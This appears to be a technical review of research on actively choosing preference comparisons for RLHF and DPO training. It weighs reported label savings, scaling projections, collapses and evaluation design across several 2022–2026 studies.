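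All the learners' win rates eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' limited capacity and expect larger models to keep improving for longer.

### Training the policy as well

Asghari and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, as the policy and updated it along with the reward model. They had 200,000 training prompts and measured each policy's win rate against the initial policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

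| | 2024 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemini Nano, never updated | Gemma, updated after every batch |
| Simulated rater | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Comparisons per batch | 32 | 64 |
| Candidate outputs per prompt | 100 | 16 |
| Ensemble | 10 networks | 100 networks |
| Selection rule behind the main result | Double Thompson sampling | Largest variance |
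| Baseline for the tenfold gain | Random pairs, with an update after every batch | Offline RLHF |

The last row matters for interpreting the two results. In the 2024 result, the baseline updated its reward model as often as the active learner, so the gain came from using uncertainty to choose questions. The 2026 figure combines active selection, newer outputs and more frequent updates, so it doesn't confirm that selection alone gives a tenfold gain.

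Actively selecting pairs may well add less when the policy also learns. With a frozen language model, random pairs consist of typical Gemini Nano answers throughout, while the final test depends on recognising the best of 100 answers. A policy in training produces better answers over time, so even random pairs start to include good ones.

The same change may make the largest-variance rule waste fewer labels than it did in 2024, because fewer go to bad outputs once the policy rarely produces them. None of the four learners in the 2026 comparison used double Thompson sampling, so it is still unclear which rule works better while the policy is learning.

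### One batch, step by step

The online algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. The policy writes sixteen outputs for each of 64 prompts. The learner picks one pair per prompt, either at random or by largest variance, and the rater chooses between them.
2. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit the 64 choices. In the active version, the 100 ensemble networks also learn from these choices, without changing the language model beneath them.
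3. The updated reward model scores the sixteen outputs for each prompt. The policy trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs.
4. The policy writes sixteen outputs for each of 64 new prompts, which the rater never sees. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

Each batch therefore uses 64 labels but 2,048 outputs, and the policy trains on 256 pairs. Even for the labelled pairs, the policy learns from the reward model's prediction instead of the rater's choice. If the rater picks the worse output, the policy doesn't learn directly from that mistake, although the reward model does.

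For an output y compared with y′, the policy's parameters change by

[p(y over y′) − ½ + ε] × ∇log π(y | x) − penalty

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the rater prefers y. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from an anchor policy, and ε is the affirmative nudge, a small positive number. The algorithm applies this rule to both outputs in a pair. If p is 0.7 for the better output and ε is 0.05, the better output gets a signal of 0.25 and the worse one a signal of −0.15. Without the nudge, the signals would be 0.20 and −0.20.

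The nudge is meant to prevent what Asghari and colleagues call "tanking", a collapse in performance during training. Lowering the learning rate delays the collapse, but the policy then performs worse than one trained with the nudge.

It isn't obvious why such a small constant should help. For outputs drawn at random from the current policy, it has no effect on the average update, because

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

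where the sums run over all possible outputs. But the algorithm trains mostly on outputs with unusually high or low scores, which are not a random sample.

The way language models assign probabilities may also contribute. A positive signal has less effect as a token's probability approaches 1, but a negative signal doesn't weaken as the probability approaches 0, so repeated negative signals can keep changing the model long after it has stopped writing the bad output. The nudge weakens negative signals and strengthens positive ones.

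### What the tenfold gain means

If people had supplied the labels at $1 to $10 each, reducing 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 would have saved between $180,000 and $1.8 million. This is the saving for matching the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000 comparisons. The ratio between the two methods' comparison counts could be different at a lower target win rate.

Asghari and colleagues also give an example of better output, on a multiple-choice question about how far a man walked at 10 km/h if he would have walked 20 km further at 14 km/h. The policy from offline RLHF sets up the right equation but makes an algebra mistake, gets 33.33 km and concludes that none of the options is correct. The policy from the active learner works out that the man walked for five hours and gives the correct answer, 50 km. They chose their examples to be simple and extreme, so this one doesn't show how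 often the active learner corrects such errors.

Another example shows which pairs of outputs the active learner selects for comparison. The prompt contains an article on Executive Order 6102, the 1933 US order against hoarding gold, and a question about the main reason for the order. The two outputs with the lowest variance give the same answer in almost the same words. The two with the highest variance also give the same answer, but one explains the economic background and the other quotes the article. The rater's choice between them would mostly show which kind of explanation the rater prefers.

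### Where the gain comes from

The four learners form a sequence from offline RLHF to the active learner, but more than one thing changes at each step.

| Step | Main change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline to periodic | Some comparisons come from newer policies | The reward model and the policy restart several times |
| Periodic to online | Both models update after every batch | The models no longer restart, and the policy update includes the nudge |
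| Online to active | The learner selects the pairs | A network with two hidden layers replaces the reward model's linear head |

Even the comparison between the two online learners doesn't fully isolate the effect of active selection, because the new head is larger and could make the reward model more accurate with the same human comparisons. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run plain online RLHF with the larger head.

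Periodic and plain online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and the active learner did best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and active selection each bring large gains, but they put a number only on the combined effect. At a given win rate, the total is the product of three ratios:

N_offline / N_active = (N_offline / N_periodic) × (N_periodic / N_online) × (N_online / N_active)

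where each N is the number of comparisons that a learner needs. Suppose plain online RLHF needed 50,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF at 200,000. Then the first two steps together would account for a factor of 4 and the last for a factor of 2.5. If it needed 100,000, the factors would be 2 and 5. A developer deciding whether to build an ensemble needs to know the last factor, because online updating doesn't require one.

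The periodic baseline was also at a disadvantage early on. Its rounds lasted 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 it was still in its first round and, like offline RLHF, had only comparisons between outputs from the initial policy. Refitting every 100 batches would have let it collect comparisons on three newer policies by then.

Asghari and colleagues rejected short rounds because they would take too much compute, which is reasonable for a project with 200,000 comparisons. But over the first 20,000, refitting every 100 batches would require processing only about 600 batches in total, compared with 3,125 for a single pass over the full offline dataset. A periodic learner on this schedule would be a fairer baseline for the active learner's early performance, and closer to how developers work, since they already collect comparisons on new policies.

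### The projected 1,000-fold gain

To project further gains, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of offline RLHF and another to those of the active learner. Both have the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n comparisons. The constant a is the number of comparisons at which the curve passes through 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The gain at any point on the active learner's curve is the number of comparisons that offline RLHF needs to reach the same win rate, divided by the number that the active learner needs. Setting the two win rates equal gives

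n_offline = a_offline × (n_active / a_active)^(b_active / b_offline)

Dividing by n_active gives

gain = C × n_active^(b_active / b_offline − 1)

where C is a constant. The gain therefore grows as a power of the number of comparisons, provided that the active learner has the larger exponent.

The projection has the gain rising from about 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million. That is a hundredfold increase in the gain for a fiftyfold increase in comparisons, so

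b_active / b_offline − 1 = log 100 / log 50 = 1.18

and the active learner's exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one. With that ratio, an improvement that takes the active learner ten times as many comparisons takes offline RLHF about 150 times as many.

The projection is very sensitive to the ratio of the exponents. If the gain at 20,000 comparisons is 10 and the ratio is 1.8 instead of 2.2, the gain at a million comparisons is about 230. If the ratio is 1.5, the gain is about 70, and if the exponents are equal, it stays at 10.

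To illustrate what the projected gain would mean for quality, suppose offline RLHF has a 70% win rate after 200,000 comparisons and an exponent of 0.1, while the active learner reaches 70% after 20,000 and has an exponent 2.18 times as large. These values are invented, but they reproduce the projected gain.

| Comparisons | Offline win rate (%) | Active win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 62 | 70 |
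| 200,000 | 70 | 82 |
| 1 million | 74 | 87 |
| 1 billion | 87 | – |

At a million comparisons, the active learner's win rate is 87%, 13 points ahead of the offline learner's 74%. The offline curve is so flat that the offline learner would need a thousand times as many comparisons to reach 87%. A 13-point lead is still valuable, but it sounds much less dramatic than a thousandfold gain in comparisons, even though both describe the same result.

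Flat curves also make the tenfold figure sensitive to small errors in the win rate. In this example, offline RLHF would need 200,000 comparisons to win 70% of the time and 280,000 to win 71%, so a difference of one percentage point changes the number of comparisons by 40%. If the researchers had recorded a single win or loss on each of the 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a 70% win rate would be 1.4 points.

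The experiments support the gain of about ten at the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000 comparisons. The projection holds only if the offline curve keeps its shape up to 1 billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. It may not, because every learner's win rate levelled off in the 2024 results, whereas the fitted formula keeps rising towards 100% as n grows. If offline RLHF levelled off below the active learner, no number of offline comparisons would let it catch up, and the gain would be infinite. If the active learner levelled off first, offline RLHF might catch up and the gain would shrink.

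### What a simulated rater leaves out

The same simulated rater supplied the training labels and judged the final policies, so the win rate measures how well each learner satisfied that rater. This is a fair test of how quickly a learner picks up a given set of preferences, but a faster learner also picks up the rater's flaws faster. If the rater overvalued long answers, for example, the active learner could win more often by writing longer ones. Having people or an unrelated model judge the final policies would show how much of the gain remains under a different judge.

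The simulated rater also answers every question immediately. The 20,000 comparisons make up about 313 batches, and the learner waits for each batch's labels before continuing. If people needed ten minutes to label a batch, the learner would wait about 52 hours in total. If each batch took a working day, the project would last more than a year. A developer could shorten the wait by using larger batches or letting the learner continue before labels arrive, but Asghari and colleagues did not test how much of the gain would remain.

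They also don't compare computing cost or elapsed time. The online algorithm generates about 640,000 outputs in 313 batches. The 200,000 offline comparisons involve 400,000 outputs before policy training begins, so it isn't clear which method needs more computation overall. The ensemble adds little computation. At $1 per comparison, the active learner would save money as long as its computing cost less than $180,000 more than offline RLHF's.

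Outside researchers would have trouble repeating the study. Gemma's weights are public, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's are not, so researchers would have to build a different rater. The published description also gives too little detail to reproduce the experiment exactly.

### Replies since March 2026

No independent replication appears to have been published. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, accepts that active selection with online updates saves labels in this simulation. It is more sceptical of the scaling claim and questions whether the same curves would hold with human annotators, other kinds of prompts or stronger starting models.

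Later research has built on the idea without repeating the experiment. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the 2024 study as part of growing recognition that active exploration matters, and describes many new algorithms for it. *AERO* (2026) also uses an ensemble of reward models, but sends only some prompts to an expensive rater and labels the rest with the ensemble's predictions.

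For the prompts that go to the rater, *AERO* combines the two selection rules from the DeepMind studies. It picks one output by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the output for which the ensemble's predictions about the winner vary most. It considers only pairs for which the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions is below a limit. This excludes pairs that the members individually predict to be close to a toss-up, but can keep pairs for which their predictions are confident and conflicting.

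For the remaining prompts, *AERO* chooses the pair whose outcome the ensemble predicts most confidently. This saves labels, but if the prediction is wrong, the error becomes training data and no rater has a chance to correct it.

However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random and uncertainty-based selection in online DPO with the same labelling budget, and found that uncertainty-based selection had little advantage.

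## Why does random selection sometimes do as well?

Random selection can match an active learner when most pairs are about equally useful, or when the learner is bad at identifying the more useful ones. It also takes almost no computation and gives a varied sample. Results from experiments comparing the two differ sharply, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers used the labels.

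### Equal labels in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues gave active and random selection equal numbers of labels and training steps in online DPO. They trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples of each. Six AI judges supplied the labels: three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled a policy's training pairs also measured that policy's win rate against its starting model.

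Their active learner first keeps the prompts on which the policy's outputs have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability most widely across possible outputs. From those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty about preferences. A request for a poem produces high entropy because a poem can start in many ways, even if the policy has already learned which poems people like.

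The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each averaged over three runs. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of them, including all six with GPT-5 judges, and active selection had the higher win rate in the other 10.

| Policy | Task | Judge | Random (%) | Active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
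| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | GPT-5 nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but with these judges its results were worse than that conclusion suggests. With active selection, the policy performed about as well on general instructions as it had before training.

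Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy taking 181 seconds instead of 9. Generating and scoring candidates accounted for most of the extra time.

That overhead matters less when labels are expensive. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, an active cycle costs about 10 cents and a random one half a cent. In the worst case for active selection, each cycle collects a single label. If people supply the labels at $1 each, active selection must then need 9% fewer labels than random selection to break even. If an AI judge supplies them at $0.01 each, it must need 86% fewer. A twentyfold overhead is therefore tolerable with human labels if active selection reduces the number needed, but it did not do so consistently in these experiments.

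### The collapses

A model can have a high win rate even when training has seriously damaged it. In one Gemma-2B run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%, so the judge rated empty replies above the starting model's answers. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On this measure, active selection sometimes did much better. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with a safety reward model as the judge, it lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random selection and gained 0.1 with active selection. With a weaker judge, it lost 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. The averages are a little misleading, because the 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9 points. Three runs would give that average and standard deviation if one lost about 28 points and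 the other two hardly changed.

Active selection did not always prevent collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed with active selection but not with random selection. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference. A developer can also catch collapses more easily by checking for empty answers and stopping early.

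The study's main limit, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tested only one selection rule. The rule used no ensemble and had no mechanism for keeping the chosen pairs varied. They also used no model above 7 billion parameters and no prompts about coding or long reasoning.

Their rule adapts one from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). There, choosing pairs by how certain the policy was about the winner beat random selection by 1% to 6% on average over nine runs, with GPT-4 both labelling and scoring. Choosing by entropy did worse than choosing by certainty, and combining the two helped slightly on one task but not consistently on both. The newer rule uses entropy for its first step, although these earlier results gave it less support than they gave certainty.

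### Thirty models and nine selection methods

Melikidze and colleagues gave their learner a much more varied set of outputs. In ActiveUltraFeedback, thirty open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters answered about 60,000 prompts in advance. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Nine methods each picked one pair of answers per prompt, and the answer with the higher score was treated as the preferred one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new DPO policy on each resulting dataset, starting each time from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

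Four of the nine methods, including random selection, ignore uncertainty. "Best of four" scores four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin scores all thirty answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no judge.

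The table lists the methods by quality gap, which is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, measured on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Method | Answers scored per prompt | Quality gap | Gain, DPO policy | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
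| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest uncertainty | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best of four | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Random selection | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

For DPO, the gap explains nearly all the variation in gains between methods. Methods with a gap of 1 or less gained under 5 points, and methods with a gap above 1.5 gained over 11. The first three rows show standard rules from research on duelling bandits, where a learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. These rules did worse than random selection because their pairs had less contrast than random pairs. MaxMinLCB and double Thompson sampling mostly paired two excellent answers. The largest-uncertainty rule favoured small, older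 models, whose answers vary unpredictably in quality.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical reason why DPO needs contrast. They take pairs of the policy's own outputs for one prompt and compute the variance of the predicted preference probabilities. They then prove that

size of the DPO gradient ≤ C × variance^(1/3)

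where C depends on the policy and the prompt. If all the outputs are about equally good, every probability is close to 50%, the variance is close to zero, and the prompt can hardly change the policy. Labels on a near-tie push the policy one way about as often as the other, so they mostly cancel.

Choosing prompts this way helped modestly. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points of length-corrected win rate. Guo and colleagues also found that training on the top tenth of the prompts in UltraFeedback gave a slightly better policy than training on the whole dataset, with a win rate of 37.0% compared with 36.4%. They did not test a random tenth, which might also have done well. They call the labels human, but GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback.

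### How much of the gain survives

DPO needed far fewer labels with the gap-seeking rules. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling produced better policies than random selection with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues base their claim of matching other methods with as little as a sixth of the data on this result. The two rules also beat random selection for DPO on three other sets of prompts.

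Random selection was much harder to beat for reward models. It finished about 5 points ahead of double Thompson sampling and 6 behind DeltaUCB. On a larger set of 272,000 prompts, it gained 36.0 points, compared with 34.8 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 38.3 for DeltaUCB.

Even DeltaUCB's lead on the original prompts may not be real. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, reward models gained an average of 28.2 points with DeltaUCB and 27.7 with double reversed Thompson sampling, about the same as the 27.8 with random selection. Policies still gained far more with DeltaUCB (10.1 points) and double reversed Thompson sampling (11.4) than with random selection (4.6).

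Tuning may explain part of the drop. For each active rule, the researchers searched a grid of twelve settings and kept the best one for each training goal. Random selection had no settings to tune. The best of twelve noisy results usually looks better than the method really is.

The training method mattered as much as the choice of pairs. SimPO is a method related to DPO that needs no reference policy and corrects for answer length. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the gain from random selection from 4.6 to 16.6 points, more than any selection method achieved with DPO. The best active rule reached 18.1 with SimPO. About three quarters of random selection's gain came from a single chat benchmark, so the larger gain is not evidence of a better policy on every kind of task.

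ActiveUltraFeedback tests active selection without online learning, because the thirty models wrote their answers beforehand. Writing the answers took about 600 GPU-hours and scoring them all took another 600, while the selection loop took 32. But the loop depended on having thirty answers per prompt to choose from, whereas random selection needs only two.

### Selection mixed with other improvements

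*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains over random selection on maths and physics problems. The policy answers each problem eight times. If enough of the answers agree, the system usually treats the most common answer as correct and creates its own training pair. It sends GPT-5 the least consistent cases and some in which the policy may be confidently wrong. GPT-5 sees the reference answer. The system also writes new problems modelled on ones it has solved.

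The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after four rounds with 300 GPT-5 labels each.

| Version | School maths (%) | Competition maths (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Active selection alone | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Active selection, self-labelled pairs and new problems | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Active selection alone accounts for 1.8 of the 9 points gained on school maths, 3.9 of about 6.4 points in physics, and none of the gain on competition maths. The rest comes from training data that the policy labelled or wrote itself, and a learner that picks its questions at random could use much of that data too. The physics result is also noisy. With random selection, physics accuracy rose from 5.1% to 9.6% between the third and fourth rounds, a larger change than the 3.9 points credited to active selection.

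Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, similar to the one Oh and colleagues used, that combines entropy with uncertainty about the preferred answer. It beat random selection in five of six combinations of model and subject. These problems have right answers, and GPT-5 had access to them, so the labels were much less noisy than judgments of helpfulness or tone.

### When the labels come from people

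Few studies have tested active selection on human labels, and most of the results are discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, their learner drew sixteen stored comparisons and received the label of the one it rated most informative. They tried ensemble variance, Thompson sampling and a rule that picks the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. After 4,096 labels and five runs, none of these methods led to significantly better predictions of human choices than random selection.

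To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the labellers with a simulated rater whose choice probabilities they knew exactly, which let them measure the ensemble's error. The correlation between that error and the ensemble's disagreement was at most 0.36. All the members had started from the same language model, and Gleave and Irving suspect that they were too similar for their disagreement to reveal their mistakes. They also warn that a fixed pool of stored pairs may understate the benefit of active selection, since a learner that can create new pairs may find better ones. On the same summarisation data, Melo and colleagues later needed a third fewer labels by also making the learner choose varied prompts, so using human labels does not necessarily make active selection fail.

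*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active selection with simulated and human raters. In the main experiments, the simulated rater always prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward, and the proposed active learner matches or beats other algorithms on most tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method does better with active selection than with random selection, and all of them predict the human choices poorly. The methods assume a single annotator, but the members of a crowd may not share one reward.

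Noise alone doesn't explain why random selection sometimes does as well as active selection. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated study of a person working with a robot, random selection needed 958 questions to reduce preference errors to 10%, while the best active rule needed 413. Adding noise to the answers raised both numbers but increased the relative advantage of active selection. Simulated noise is usually independent from one answer to the next, but real people get tired, share biases and disagree with each other in consistent ways. A learning algorithm can wrongly treat these effects as something it has yet to learn.

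### Why the results disagree

The most convincing explanation is how the learner uses each label. In DPO, the policy trains on the same pair that the judge compares, so that pair has to be informative and also have a large quality gap. These two requirements often conflict. With a separate reward model, the learner can get a label for a close or puzzling pair, use it to improve the reward model's scores, and then train the policy on other pairs with a large gap.

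The online active learner of Asghari and colleagues works this way. It selects the pair with the largest variance for comparison, but much of its policy training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs. A similar uncertainty rule was among the worst for DPO in ActiveUltraFeedback. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive with their online method. The active learner's larger reward head did not improve their other learners, so pair selection probably accounts for the active learner's lead over plain online RLHF.

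This explanation still needs a direct test that runs the same active learner with and without a reward model. A result from ActiveUltraFeedback counts against a simple version of it. The largest-uncertainty rule beat random selection by only 1.9 points for reward models, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. But those were new reward models trained on the finished dataset, whereas the reward model in the Google DeepMind system learns from each answer and helps choose the next question.

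The variety of the candidate outputs also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted double reversed Thompson sampling to answers from the fifteen largest models, the gain for DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 9.0. A single policy's outputs resemble one another more than the outputs of thirty models do, so an active learner in online DPO has less to choose from. This fits Oh and colleagues' view that random pairs from the current policy are already good training data. Limited variety can't fully explain why random selection sometimes does as well, though, since the sixteen candidates in the Google DeepMind experiments also came from one policy.

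Oh and colleagues also suggest that modern language models already know so much that they need only slight adjustment, which almost any sample of comparisons can provide. The results in *COACT* support this only where a model already scores near the top of the scale. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 88% on school maths, and after four rounds only 1.3 points separated the best method from the worst. The same model started at 36% in physics, where even the simpler active rule finished 8 points ahead of random selection.

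The choice of judge can change the result too. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, Oh and colleagues found almost no difference between the selection methods when two of the reward models were the judges, but a 19-point advantage for random selection when GPT-5 mini was. A rule that selects for large gaps may also favor responses that the judge overrates. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons in one validation test, so some of the large gaps in its scores may not match differences that people would see.

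Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Gemma-2B's win rate with the safety judge was 21 points higher with active selection than with random selection, but each average came from three runs with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so even a lead this large is weak evidence that active selection is better. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs. For example, if the standard deviation across runs is 3 points, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about sixteen runs per method.

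### Does actively chosen data stay useful?

Developers keep comparisons for years, so it matters whether data chosen for one model still helps another. ActiveUltraFeedback gives some evidence that it can. The ensemble that chose the pairs was built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the models that learned from those pairs were based on Llama. Similarly, Guo and colleagues chose prompts for an 8-billion-parameter policy using reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On each dataset, the resulting win rates differed by no more than about 1 point.

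Pairs transfer less reliably to another purpose. DeltaQwen's pairs produced the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model. Pairs chosen by the largest-uncertainty rule did little harm with DPO, but with IPO, another direct training method, the policy's accuracy on school maths fell from 76% to almost zero.

The reason for choosing a pair probably affects how long it stays useful. A pair with one good answer and one bad one can help train almost any model. A pair chosen because one particular ensemble disagreed on it reflects what that ensemble had yet to learn, and a newer model may have learned it already. None of these experiments tests whether comparisons chosen for one policy are better for training its successor than a random set of the same size, which is the case developers would care about most.

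Actively chosen comparisons also make a poor test set. If a learner selects close comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on them will be lower than its accuracy on ordinary outputs. Setting aside a randomly chosen tenth of the labels would give the developer a fair test for each new model.

### What a fair comparison needs

The experiments differ in who supplied the labels, what measured the result and how often the researchers repeated each run.

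| Experiment | Labels from | Result measured by | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Held-out human choices | 5 |
| *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 9 |
| Oh and colleagues | Six AI judges | The same judges and seven benchmarks | 3 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Public benchmarks | 5 for two of the rules |
| Asghari and colleagues | A simulated rater | The same simulated rater | Not stated |

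A fair comparison gives every method the same number of labels and counts all of them. MaxMin uses one pair per prompt, but the judge has to score thirty answers to find it. Tuning also uses labels, because an active learner selects different pairs under each new setting. A developer who tried twelve settings with human labellers would have to pay for up to twelve sets of labels, a cost that doesn't show up in a simulation.

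Experiments that compare active and random selection should also equalize computation and elapsed time, or at least report them. If active selection takes twenty times as long per cycle, the random learner should be allowed to use the extra time, perhaps to generate more outputs or run more policy updates on its reward model's scores.

The active learner should also be compared with two baselines that use the same reward-model architecture. One is plain online RLHF, to isolate the effect of selection. The other is periodic RLHF with rounds short enough to allow several refits within the labelling budget.

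The final score should come from a judge that supplied no training labels, and the evaluation should include benchmarks to catch collapses. Averages can also miss a real benefit over random selection, because failures on rare prompts hardly affect them. Das and colleagues constructed a case in which choosing prompts at random leaves a lasting gap between the learner's policy and the best one. A comparison should therefore include rare and difficult prompts and report their results separately.

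People would ideally provide both the labels and the final judgments. They should label comparisons while the policy trains, because with stored labels we can't measure whether an active learner's questions tire people or how much waiting for answers slows the learner. Three learners with five runs each and 20,000 comparisons per run would need 300,000 labels, or at least $300,000 at $1 each. Judging the fifteen final policies to within 3 points would add about $16,500. With 5,000 comparisons per run, the total would fall to about $91,500.
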